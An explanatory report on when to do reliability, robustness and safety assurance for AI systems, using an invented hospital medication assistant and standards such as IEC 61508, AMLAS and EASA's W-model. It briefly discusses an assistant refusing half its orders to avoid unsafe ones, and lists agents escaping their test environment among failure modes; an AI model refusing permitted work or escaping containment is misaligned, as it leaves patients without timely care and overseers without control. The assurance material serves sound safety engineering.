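# Assigning reliability, robustness and safety work to the engineering phases of an AI system

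## Assurance, engineering phases and the three properties

Assurance of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is work that produces evidence to justify confidence that the system has a stated property, such as that a car stops for pedestrians or that a hospital program lets no dangerous prescription through. Engineers do some of this work while writing the system's requirements, some while designing it, some once there is something to test, and some after release, when people already depend on it. The timing matters because each phase offers different things to examine, and if the requirements omit a danger, the later tests probably will too.

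In this invented example, a hospital medication assistant handles 400 orders a day. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) reads the doctors' free-text notes and drafts an order. A rule engine rejects any dose above the limit for the patient's weight. A pharmacist then decides whether to approve the order. The target is at most 1 unsafe order passed by the software per 10,000 orders. At 400 orders a day, meeting the target means that at most about 15 unsafe orders reach the pharmacist each year.

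### Assurance, verification and validation

*Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international vocabulary standard from ISO/IEC/IEEE, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. A claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of some property and on the uncertainty of that value, under stated conditions and for a stated time. "The assistant is safe" is too vague to qualify. "In this hospital, over the coming year, the software passes at most 1 unsafe order per 10,000" would qualify if it also included a figure for how sure the hospital wants to be. A safety case is the whole argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

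Some writers define assurance more broadly. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) defines AI assurance as a process that makes outcomes valid, ethical, unbiased, fair and explainable to a layman, among other things. Under the narrower definition, assurance can concern any property, as long as somebody states which one.

Assurance relies mainly on two kinds of checking, verification and validation. Verification checks that what was built meets its written specification, while validation checks that the system meets the real need in its intended setting. NASA's systems engineering handbook ties verification to the "shall" statements in the requirements, each of which needs proof, and validation to the product's purpose and its users' expectations. NASA also expresses the difference as two questions, "Was the end product realized right?" for verification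 and "Was the right end product realized?" for validation. Either can be done by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, so an observer often can't tell which one is under way just by watching.

For the medication assistant, feeding the rule engine an overdose and confirming that it rejects the order is verification, while finding out whether pharmacists on a busy afternoon end up approving the right orders is validation. Usage varies here too. Batarseh and colleagues adopt a definition under which validation determines whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which NASA calls verification. Because the terms vary, it helps to check what the testers compared the system with when reading any test report.

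Verification tests a system against its requirements, so it cannot expose flaws in the requirements themselves. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, writes in a column for Communications of the ACM that she has seen hundreds of software-related accidents in 40 years, and that none involved a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. The requirements were at fault. These are one engineer's cases, not a random sample. Leveson also doubts that validation fully solves the problem, because validators too rely on some idea of what the system should do.

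### Five phases and the V-model

A simple division of the engineering work has five phases, each of which leaves something behind that people can examine.

| Phase | What it produces | In the medication assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements document | The target of 1 in 10,000, and where and for whom it applies |
| Design | Design | The split of work between model, rule engine and pharmacist |
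| Verification | Built components, checked against their specifications | The language model and the rule engine, each tested alone |
| Validation | Integrated system, checked in its intended setting | Both components connected to hospital records, with pharmacists using them |
| Operation | Operating record | Drafts, rejections, pharmacists' corrections, incidents |

The requirements document also fixes the operating conditions, which are the users, inputs, environment and connected systems that the approval covers. During validation, a hospital may run the assistant on live inputs while staff record its outputs but do not use them. This is called shadow mode, or usually a silent trial in medicine. After release, the main worry is drift, a change in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. A new drug on the market can cause it. Designers can also build in a runtime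 monitor, a part that tracks inputs, outputs or internal state during use and can warn, block or switch to a fallback.

Engineers often draw the phases as a V. In the US Federal Highway Administration's *High-level Systems Engineering Overview*, the left leg runs down from the users' needs through the requirements to design and building at the bottom. The right leg runs up through testing to validation. Arrows across the middle link testing to the requirements and validation to the users' needs, so engineers use what they write on the left as the standard for the checks on the right.

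Time runs from left to right in the V diagram, but the order is looser in practice. NASA allows validation in every phase, using models and other early products, because changing direction costs less early on. Published schemes for AI also divide the work differently. For example, ISO/IEC's *Information technology*, a vocabulary standard for AI, has seven stages, from inception to retirement. Engineers also disagree about how well a V suits a system that learns from data.

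### Reliability, robustness and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period or number of uses under stated conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute, takes a similar definition from an international standard, but calls reliability an "ability", whereas engineers who want to calculate it use a probability. If each order has the same small chance *p* of being unsafe and passing the software, and the orders are independent, then the chance that this never happens in *n* orders is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A medication assistant that exactly meets its target of *p* = 0.0001 has about a 37 percent chance of letting no unsafe orders through in 10,000. Independence is doubtful, though, because a model that misreads one doctor's abbreviation may misread it forty times in a week.

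Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when inputs or conditions depart from normal, by accident or by attack. One measure is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones. A system that gets 90 percent of cases right on clean notes and 72 percent on notes full of typing errors scores 0.8.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for sorting out Chinese safety terminology, covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Acceptability is partly a social judgement, because ISO/IEC/IEEE define tolerable risk by the current values of society. In *Safety-III*, a paper on healthcare, Leveson (2026) prefers to put less emphasis on probability. She defines safety as freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable, and focuses engineering on hazards, which are system states that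 can lead to such losses. Giving a patient the wrong medication is one of her examples. Under either definition, safety is a property of the whole system in use, including the people, so there is no safety to measure in a language model on its own.

A system can easily have one of the three properties and lack another. In slides on the battery fires aboard Boeing's 787 airliner, Leveson describes a system that shut down various electronics, including ventilation, so nobody could direct the smoke out of the cabin. The software met all of its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. Her column in Communications of the ACM describes navigation software that was safe in the Ariane 4 launcher but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. The medication assistant could also cause harm while both of its components met their specifications. The model could copy the doctor's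 dose faithfully and the rule engine could compare it correctly with the limit for the patient's weight, but the normal dose would be too much if the patient's kidneys were failing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common accuracy score for classifiers, makes the general point that many accidents happen while everything in the system works as intended.

A system can also be safe without being very reliable. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) gives the example of weather prediction in aviation, where a wrong forecast may cost money but is typically acceptable because pilots get real-time measurements and train for sudden changes. A system might also avoid unsafe outputs by refusing work. If the assistant declined to draft half of its 400 daily orders and left them to the pharmacist, it might never pass an unsafe one, but it would fail at its job half the time.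 Whether refusing is safe also depends on the rest of the hospital. If the pharmacist has to write 200 extra orders by hand, a patient's antibiotic may arrive late, and the delay can cause harm that isn't included in a count of unsafe drafts.

A system can do well on average and still be fragile. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models as agents, meaning programs that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. They used 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, ran each task five times, and also tried five rewordings of each instruction that kept its meaning. Models that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. Most coped well with deliberately injected technical faults, but many lost accuracy when only the wording changed. Over two years of model releases, accuracy had improved a lot and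 overall reliability only a little. The test covers only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, so the gap between the two improvements may well differ elsewhere.

Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. If a model solves a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the overall figure is the mean across tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed 80 percent of the time. The first always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 20, so it scores a perfect 1. The second solves every task four times out of five and scores 0.36. Staff can learn which 20 tasks to keep away from the first agent, but the second could fail at any task. A perfect score does not show that the failures are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability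 score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent would still have a high average.

### What a reliability claim needs

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence.

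The failure definition has to cover unacceptable ways of reaching a result as well as wrong results. It also has to specify when a refusal is a failure. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and passes the case to a human. Under that rule, some of the assistant's 200 refusals would be successes, and others, on clear notes, would be failures. Without a written rule, a hospital could report very different reliability figures from the same log, depending on how it counted refusals.

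Operating conditions include the intended users, the range of inputs, the connected tools and any expected attacks. Evidence comes from testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and stays valid only while the operating conditions remain materially the same.

Evidence also needs to include a measure of use, such as miles driven, as the California road-test records reanalysed by Pan and colleagues show. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 disengagements (exits from self-driving mode) and Zoox reported 58. Zoox's rate was nonetheless about seven times higher, at 0.593 disengagements per thousand miles against Waymo's 0.083. The definition of failure limits what either the counts or the rates can show, because a disengagement is not a crash, and dangerous behaviour is not counted if nobody takes over.

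On one point Pan and colleagues seem to contradict Leveson, who writes that "Safety depends on context, while reliability does not." Her example is a gun that fires as dependably in a crowded mall as in an empty desert. Much of the disagreement is about whether to record harm under reliability or under safety. For Leveson, reliability is about whether a thing performs its function, and the crowd doesn't affect that. Pan and colleagues count unsafe and unauthorised actions as failures, so their notion of reliability includes much of safety. This works for the dangers that somebody thought to list. If nobody listed failing kidneys, the assistant can meet a reliability target of 1 in 10,000 and still harm patients, which is a good reason to keep reliability and safety as separate terms.

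### Learned and symbolic components

What counts as good evidence also depends on how a component gets its behaviour. Symbolic components, such as rule engines, planners and access policies, follow explicit rules or logic, while learned components get their behaviour from training on data.

A person can read the assistant's dose rule, which rejects an order if the dose exceeds the limit per kilogram times the patient's weight. Because the rule is explicit, an engineer can reason about all possible orders at once and may be able to give a formal proof. This is a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by computer, that a program satisfies a precise specification in every case its assumptions allow. If a nurse enters a 60-kilogram patient's weight in pounds, the rule engine will treat it as 132 kilograms and allow doses up to more than twice the proper limit. The proof will still be correct,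 because it depends on the assumption that weights are entered in kilograms.

A learned component contains no explicit rule that engineers can read. They specify it largely through data, by collecting examples of what it should do, and a hospital that buys a language model has not chosen most of those examples. In *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, Pullum reports that engineers surveyed in 2019 named several difficulties: it is often hard or impossible to say what the right output is for each input, perfect accuracy is unattainable, and nobody knows exactly how the component will behave on inputs unlike those already tested. Pullum adds that there is no strong guarantee of when a data set is large enough. Engineers therefore run the component on a sample, count the errors and infer an error rate, which holds for inputs that resemble the sample.

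A language model is a learned component, even though it can write out what looks like step-by-step reasoning. Pan and colleagues contrast it with older expert systems, whose inference rules people could inspect. A language model's written reasoning can be unsound even when the answer is right, and it may not reflect how the model reached the answer. Repeating a run is not a reliable check either, because the results can vary. Rabanser and colleagues found such variation even after setting the models' randomness control to zero wherever the provider allowed it, and they attributed it to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and server load.

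Designers can make a language model's output easier to check by having the model fill in a fixed form with drug, dose and frequency. The rule engine can then reject a form that has no dose or a dose over the limit. But if the doctor wrote 5 milligrams, the model entered 50, and 50 is under the limit for that patient, a rule based on weight will not catch the error. To learn how often that happens, someone has to compare a large number of drafts with the doctors' notes.

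## How an activity is assigned to a phase

A hospital could compare the medication assistant's drafts with the doctors' notes at several different times. It could use old notes before buying the language model, live notes before release, or a monthly sample once pharmacists depend on the assistant. The work would look much the same each time, but the results would support different claims and leave the hospital with different options. Five questions help to decide when to do a check like this:

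1. Which claim does the activity support?
2. Which artefact (a document, data set, component or log) must exist first?
3. Who can act on the result?
4. How costly would it be to find the problem later?
5. How much rigour does the possible harm demand?

An activity generally belongs in the earliest phase in which its artefact exists and somebody can still act on the result. If the claim also depends on something that only appears later, such as real users, engineers have to repeat the activity then. The last two questions mostly determine how much effort the activity deserves. In the keynote *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), Shaw calls for a "field guide" that would answer similar questions for every assurance technique: which properties it covers, what information and skill it needs, what it costs, how much confidence it gives and which stage of development it suits. Shaw argues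 that engineers find it hard to make principled choices between techniques without such a guide.

### Working through the questions

The claim being checked determines what to examine. "The requirements cover patients with failing kidneys" is a claim about a document, so a pharmacist can check it by reading. "The model copies the dose correctly" is about a component, so somebody has to run the model. "Pharmacists catch wrong drafts" is about people using the whole system, so checking it requires validation or at least a realistic mock-up.

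Artefacts include data, which teams easily overlook. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. According to Shaw, the company first explained, in essence, that it had validated the code in February and released only data that night. The assistant's table of dose limits is data too. A proof that the rule engine compares doses correctly does not show that the limits in the table are right. A pharmacist can check the table as soon as somebody has written it, well before there is a rule engine to test.

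A result also has to reach someone who can act on it. A hospital that buys a language model usually cannot retrain it. If the model misreads an abbreviation, the hospital can reword its instructions to the model, add a rule or send notes containing that abbreviation straight to the pharmacist. The best remedy may be to choose a different model, but that is much harder once the hospital has signed a contract. So a small test on old notes belongs in the design phase, before the purchase, and the full test can follow in verification. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage, including leaders, developers, end users and affected communities. The paper reports trials of its framework on two real systems and interviews with six experts, so the evidence that it helps is still early.

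Kim and colleagues also note that problems are typically easier and cheaper to fix early. If a pharmacist points out the danger to patients with failing kidneys while the team is writing requirements, the team can add a requirement. If the danger is found during validation, the team might have to connect the assistant to laboratory results, write a new rule and repeat many of its tests. After release, the hospital might learn of the danger only when a patient is injured. But early checks can waste effort. A test on last year's notes is of little use if the hospital is about to replace its records system.

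Shaw bases the level of rigour on the consequences of failure and the chance that a person will notice a developing problem and step in. If the hospital later let the assistant send routine orders to the ward without a pharmacist, the same claim about 1 order in 10,000 would need much stronger evidence. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, similarly proposes to adjust assurance requirements to an AI system's level of authority and its effect on safety, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

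### How safety standards grade techniques

Safety engineers graded techniques by possible harm long before machine learning became common. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The standard lists techniques for each kind of work and recommends most of them more strongly at higher levels. *The Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 61508 and a Revised Proposal* (Hennell, Woodcock and Woodward) reproduces the entry for code verification from the 1998 edition. That entry makes no recommendation for or against formal proof and probabilistic testing at SIL 1.

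| Way of checking the code | Recommended at | Highly recommended at |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | SIL 2 and 3 | SIL 4 |
| Probabilistic testing | SIL 2 and 3 | SIL 4 |
| Static analysis (examining code without running it) | SIL 1 | SIL 2 to 4 |
| Dynamic analysis and testing | SIL 1 | SIL 2 to 4 |
| Software complexity metrics | All four levels | No level |

ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, has levels A to D. Its table of ways to handle software errors belongs to the design phase. As *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains, the standard highly recommends only one of these methods at level C, graceful degradation (carrying on with reduced functions). At level D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

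Each SIL also stands for a range of failure rates. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 4 between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. At 400 orders a day, the medication assistant's invented target of 1 unsafe order per 10,000 is about 0.0017 unsafe orders per hour, more than 150 times the highest rate for SIL 1. The comparison is a bit unfair, because a pharmacist still looks at every order and many unsafe orders would do no harm. Even so, a hospital that followed the recommendations for SIL 1 could not assume that it had matched the standard's failure rate.

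The link between techniques and failure rates is weak. Hennell and colleagues complain that it is not obvious how using a particular set of techniques relates to the target probability of failure. They add that each technique finds particular kinds of defect, and the standard gives no reason why those defects matter less at the lower levels. They would require sets of techniques that can each find every type of fault, with one set at SIL 2, two independent sets at SIL 3 and three at SIL 4. If each of three sets left a failure probability of 10⁻², and the sets were independent, the combined probability would be 10⁻⁶. But they admit that estimating those probabilities is very difficult and that nobody knows how independent the sets are, so their scheme doesn't provide a clear link either.

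"Highly recommended" also does not mean required. IEC 61508 does not demand formal methods even at SIL 4, and *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020) reports that major European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to make them mandatory. The term "formal method" is vague too. A chapter from RVS, a German safety research group, gives the example of an engineer who draws a design in UML, a common diagram notation, and automatically generates code from it. Most eminent software engineers the writer knows would not call the diagram a formal method, yet the process as a whole might satisfy the standard. A ticked box in one of these tables is therefore poor evidence unless someone states what the engineers proved.

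Learned components fit the tables badly. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) lists eight methods that ISO 26262 gives for verifying a unit of software, including walk-throughs, inspection, formal verification and several kinds of code analysis. Most of them require code to read. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) concludes that some of the standard's requirements cannot apply to machine-learned units. It gives code inspection and structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run, as examples of practices that need special treatment. Researchers tried to replace structural coverage with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, but *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) reports that later studies found it insufficient.

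The next edition of IEC 61508 may not help much. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the edition's expected publication date. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the scope of that part now mentions AI, but the related requirements are limited to hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance.

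### A matrix for the medication assistant

The matrix below applies the five questions to the medication assistant. Each cell gives one activity and the evidence it produces. The assistant and the activities are invented, and a real project would need many more activities.

| Phase | Reliability | Robustness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Define an unsafe order, and say when a refusal counts as a failure. Evidence: signed definitions beside the target of 1 in 10,000. | List the kinds of unusual note the assistant must cope with, such as typing errors and unfamiliar abbreviations. Evidence: the list, with the acceptable loss of accuracy for each kind. | Ask doctors, nurses and pharmacists how a wrong or late order could hurt a patient. Evidence: a hazard log that links each danger to a requirement. |
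| Design | Try several language models on a few hundred old notes before buying one. Evidence: error counts for each model. | Decide what happens when the model leaves a field empty or the records system is down. Evidence: a table of faults and fallbacks. | Match each hazard with the part that should stop it. Evidence: a table that shows any hazard with no barrier, such as failing kidneys. |
| Verification | Run the chosen model on thousands of old notes whose correct orders pharmacists have agreed. Evidence: an error rate with its uncertainty. | Repeat the run with typing errors, rewordings and misleading text added. Evidence: accuracy for each change, divided by accuracy on clean notes. | Prove that the rule engine never passes a dose above the limit for the recorded weight. Evidence: a computer-checked proof and its assumptions. |
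| Validation | Run the connected system in shadow mode and have pharmacists judge its output. Evidence: unsafe orders passed, out of all orders seen. | Compare shadow-mode results across wards, shifts and newly arrived doctors. Evidence: separate results for each group. | Give pharmacists realistic sessions with wrong drafts mixed in. Evidence: the share of wrong drafts they catch. |
| Operation | Audit a random sample of passed orders every month. Evidence: a dated record of the unsafe rate. | Have a runtime monitor flag new drug names and note formats. Evidence: a log of alarms and what staff did about them. | Investigate every injury and near miss. Evidence: incident reports and an updated hazard log. |

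A weakness in one row often creates work in a later one. The proof about the rule engine depends on correctly entered weights, so during validation somebody has to look at how nurses enter them, and after release somebody has to watch for implausible ones. Later activities also use earlier evidence. For example, the wrong drafts in the pharmacists' sessions should come from the hazard log.

One technique can also serve in several phases. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025), a case study of industrial controllers, notes that IEC 61508 recommends formal methods in different parts of the lifecycle depending on how critical the component is, while a related standard, IEC 61511, recommends them for specifying requirements. If the hospital's engineers wrote the dose rule in a formal language at the start, they would have to state the unit of weight, and might notice the risk of confusing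 pounds with kilograms before anyone wrote code. They would still need to build the rule engine before they could prove that it follows the rule.

Separate columns help show which problems no team is checking for. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025), most of whose authors work for the US Defense Department, describes security testers who look only for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board that confirms a robot's mechanical reliability. The robot can pass both reviews even though a slightly altered input would make it move dangerously. A hospital could make the same mistake if its IT department checked for intruders and its pharmacists checked doses, but nobody tested the model with a note containing text that might mislead it.

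The evidence in the cells also varies in quality. Shaw suggests recording each property's name, its value, how credible the value is and where it came from. For the assistant's rate of unsafe orders, the record might have separate entries for the target of 1 in 10,000 from the requirements, an estimate from old notes and a count from shadow mode, so that readers are less likely to mistake the target for a measurement.

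*The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes a broader grid of six phases and nine principles, including privacy and fairness, with stricter controls for riskier systems. The grid works as a checklist, but its entries are general. For example, the safety entry for verification and validation lists "stress testing, scenario simulation, and independent validation", so a hospital would still have to decide which stresses and scenarios to use.

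### Where published schemes disagree

Published schemes differ partly because they divide up different things. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work on a single learned component into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. The stages contain 17 activities, and a letter identifies each document or data set they use or produce. For example, the component's safety requirements are artefact H, and the team needs them before it can write its data requirements. Every stage ends with a written piece of the safety argument, so the team builds the safety case as it develops the component.

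This makes AMLAS very precise about what must exist first. Engineers have since applied it to a pedestrian braking system, but its scope is narrow. It takes the whole system's safety requirements, including the acceptable level of risk, as an input and assumes they are correct. If the hospital omitted failing kidneys from its system requirements, the team could complete all 17 activities without discovering the omission. AMLAS also concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before release, and its last stage is integrating and testing the component.

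Ellis and colleagues, who focus on autonomous vehicles, start from techniques and sort them along a V-model into three groups. Development covers design and integration, and includes safer training methods, uncertainty estimates and formal methods. Acquisition covers test and evaluation. Sustainment covers operation and maintenance, including runtime monitoring. They conclude from the number of references in each part of their paper that most research serves development. This measure is rough and the margin is small, since the development part cites about 26 works, the acquisition part 24 and the sustainment part 10. The clearer finding is that little research serves systems already in use.

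*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, November 2026), a survey, seems to find the opposite. It sorts 355 papers into five stages, and a paper can count in more than one. Testing and assurance appear in 215 papers, architecture and design in 127, implementation and integration in 76, maintenance in 49 and requirements in 26. Much of the difference could come from how the stages are divided. Ellis and colleagues put design and integration together under development, and Ge and colleagues' figures for architecture and implementation add up to 203, close to the 215 for testing. Both surveys find little on maintenance. The low figure for requirements is more worrying if Leveson is right that software accidents mostly start there, although a count of papers doesn't show how practising engineers spend their time.

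Schemes also place the same tool in different phases. Ellis and colleagues put runtime monitors under sustainment, because that is when they run, while Kandikatla and Radeljić have engineers build monitoring functions during design and development. Building a monitor and responding to it are separate activities, done by different people. Kandikatla and Radeljić also mention shadow mode as a form of monitoring, but it counts as validation in this report because staff do not yet use the outputs.

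Kapusta and colleagues organise the work by claims instead of engineering phases. Developers first prepare by writing down what they will claim about the system and what evidence each claim needs. They then establish assurance through repeated rounds of assessment and improvement, and maintain it after release by reassessing at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear. The framework doesn't prescribe methods, roles or levels of acceptable risk, so it can fit around almost any existing process, but a hospital using it would still have to work out what to test and when.

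Aviation has the most detailed answer to where training belongs. EASA's concept paper on machine learning extends the V-model into a W-shaped process, adding steps for training a model and verifying how it learned. A draft industry standard, ED-324, also uses a W. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) explains that the first V of the W ends with a check on the trained model, and the second covers putting the model onto the aircraft's hardware and showing that its behaviour is preserved. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that regulators will accept ED-324 as a way of complying with EASA's future rules.

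Those rules are still being developed. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that a proposed third issue of the concept paper widens its scope from machine learning to AI in general and renumbers the objectives. For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to supplement ISO 26262 for AI components. It covers safety requirements, data, verification, validation and, unlike AMLAS, operation.

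The W shape is a poor fit for the medication assistant. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), which describes drones that take commands through a language model, notes that EASA's process assumes the developer controls training, which users of somebody else's model do not. The drone system's developers instead followed an ordinary V informally, with 937 tests of individual tools and safety checks and 116 tests against simulated autopilots. These tests do not make up for the missing information about training. In a paper for a 2026 aviation meeting, EASA writes that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". If so, a hospital that buys a model lacks part of the evidence that an aircraft maker would have to produce, and has to rely more on its own tests and on the parts around the model.

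### Does machine learning break the V-model?

The V-model lets different suppliers share the work, as Shaw notes, because each has a precise specification. But Shaw also reports an argument by Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. The objection is easier to judge after splitting the V-model into three premises:

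1. Engineers can decompose the system's requirements into requirements for its parts.
2. They can check each part against its own requirements.
3. Parts that pass their checks combine into a system that meets the original requirements.

Decomposition stops early for a learned component. Engineers can require the language model to copy doses correctly, but they cannot specify what each of its internal numbers should be, as they could specify each function in an ordinary program. Checking is also incomplete, because testers can only sample the possible inputs. Ellis and colleagues calculate that there are 16,777,216 to the power of 65,536 possible colour images of just 256 by 256 pixels. Connecting the parts during composition then changes their inputs, which may no longer resemble the tested sample. For example, pharmacists who get used to good drafts may read them less carefully, so an error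 rate measured before the assistant was introduced may no longer apply.

Conventional software does not always satisfy the premises either. Shaw retells an example of Leveson's, in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor and had to leave "all controlled variables as they were" if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers took this to mean software values such as the valve setting. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, and the reactor overheated. The decomposition was wrong even though the system used no machine learning. This makes the V-model look less rigorous than the objection implies, but doesn't make the premises any truer for language models.

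One response to the problem with decomposition is to write requirements for the data. In AMLAS, these cover the data's relevance to the intended setting, accuracy, balance and completeness. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of requiring at least three experts to check each image for a skin-cancer classifier. The hospital could require notes from every ward, agreement between two pharmacists on each correct order, and a minimum number of notes for rarely used drugs. Engineers can check all of these before running the model. But a data set can be complete only relative to the categories somebody has listed. A hospital that buys its model also can't set requirements for the training data, only for the test data.

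Setting statistical targets resolves much of the complaint about checking. IEC 61508 defines its levels by failure probabilities and highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, so using probabilities doesn't in itself break the V-model. But testers must be able to collect enough evidence to show that the system meets its target. A rate of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour means one failure in about 11,000 years of continuous running, which no ordinary test could demonstrate. The assistant's target is much easier to demonstrate, though doing so still takes a lot of orders.

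Imrie and colleagues use such targets in their adaptation of AMLAS to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards by trial and error as it interacts with its surroundings. They therefore replace AMLAS's fixed data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers cannot see it while they build the model. In the example, a simulated vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and collide with an obstacle in at most 10 percent of missions. In the developers' 1,000 random trials, the vehicle reached its goal in 60.2 percent, spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones and collided in 7.6 percent, so they passed it on.

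The verification team got similar results from 500 random trials, then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. In these, success fell to 57.6 percent and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, missing two of the three requirements. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to the stage where the team writes its plans. Independent, targeted testing clearly helped, but the example also shows how easy it is to misuse a statistical target. A success rate of 60.2 percent over 1,000 trials has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the developers had not shown that the true rate was at least 60 percent, and the later drop to 57.6 percent could be chance. An average of 15.9 steps also doesn't show that every mission stayed within 20, though the later average of 23.5 proves that some went over.

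The example also illustrates iteration, another common reply. A team does not have to get the decomposition right the first time if it can revise the data, the model or the requirements after a failed check. The drone developers likewise went through their V more than once. But a team that keeps adjusting a model after seeing the same test results gradually fits the model to the test, a problem that ordinary software mostly avoids. Each round therefore needs fresh verification data, and the hospital has a limited number of old notes about rare drugs.

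Containment by design makes the system's safety depend less on the learned component. Hawkins and colleagues note that the learned component may carry a smaller burden of assurance if non-learned components provide redundancy. For example, if the rule engine stopped 90 percent of the model's unsafe drafts, the model could produce 10 unsafe drafts per 10,000 and the software would still meet its target of 1. But the share stopped depends on which mistakes the model makes. If a newer model produced only 6 unsafe drafts per 10,000, mostly misread doses that stayed below the weight limit, the rule engine might stop only half of them. The software would then pass 3 per 10,000, three times the target, even though the model had improved and the rule engine had not changed.

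Composition is therefore the weakest of the three premises. The V-model is still useful for deciding what to compare each check with, and Ellis and colleagues use it only to classify techniques. But the hospital can't calculate the assistant's unsafe rate by combining separate test results for the model and the rule engine. It has to connect the two components and count the unsafe orders that get through.

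## Requirements that later phases can test

A testable requirement states what must happen, how often it may fail to happen and under what conditions. Engineers usually start from the harm they want to prevent and derive numerical limits from it.

Aviation's record suggests that getting safety requirements right is harder than checking the finished product. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews, static analysis and testing. They attribute all modern aircraft failures to the earlier step of confirming that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose engineers had not addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor. They give no counts, but their claim fits Leveson's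 experience with software accidents.

### Drawing the boundary and finding hazards

A team first has to decide what counts as the system. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, one cause of failure in complex systems is drawing this boundary too narrowly, around the equipment or the algorithm alone. If the hospital draws the boundary around the language model, it leaves out the nurses who enter patients' weights, the records system and the pharmacist. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, divides the analysis into four activities. The table's last column applies them to the invented medication assistant.

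| Activity | What the analysts do | In the medication assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Choose the boundary and look up known problems with similar AI | Include weight entry, the records system and the pharmacist |
| Modelling | Describe the system from several viewpoints, such as architecture, human tasks and supply chain | Draw who passes what to whom, from the doctor's note to the ward |
| Hazard identification | Use prompts to challenge each part and connection | Ask what happens if a dose is too high, missing or meant for someone else |
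| Risk acceptance and monitoring | Decide which risks to accept and when to repeat the analysis | Repeat it when the supplier changes the model or a new ward joins |

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of several ways to do the third activity. A team goes through the parts one by one and works out how each could fail, why, and how anyone would notice. Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI with a table of 12 failure modes, from drift to agents that escape their test environment. Five are relevant here. The warning signs below come from Pan and colleagues, but the examples and requirements are invented.

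| Failure mode | Warning sign | Example | Requirement it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | New errors on a fixed set of known cases | Doctors start using a new brand name | Send any drug name not on the approved list to the pharmacist |
| Brittleness | Large change after rewording | The model reads "5 mg" correctly but not "5mg" | A maximum share of drafts whose dose changes with the wording |
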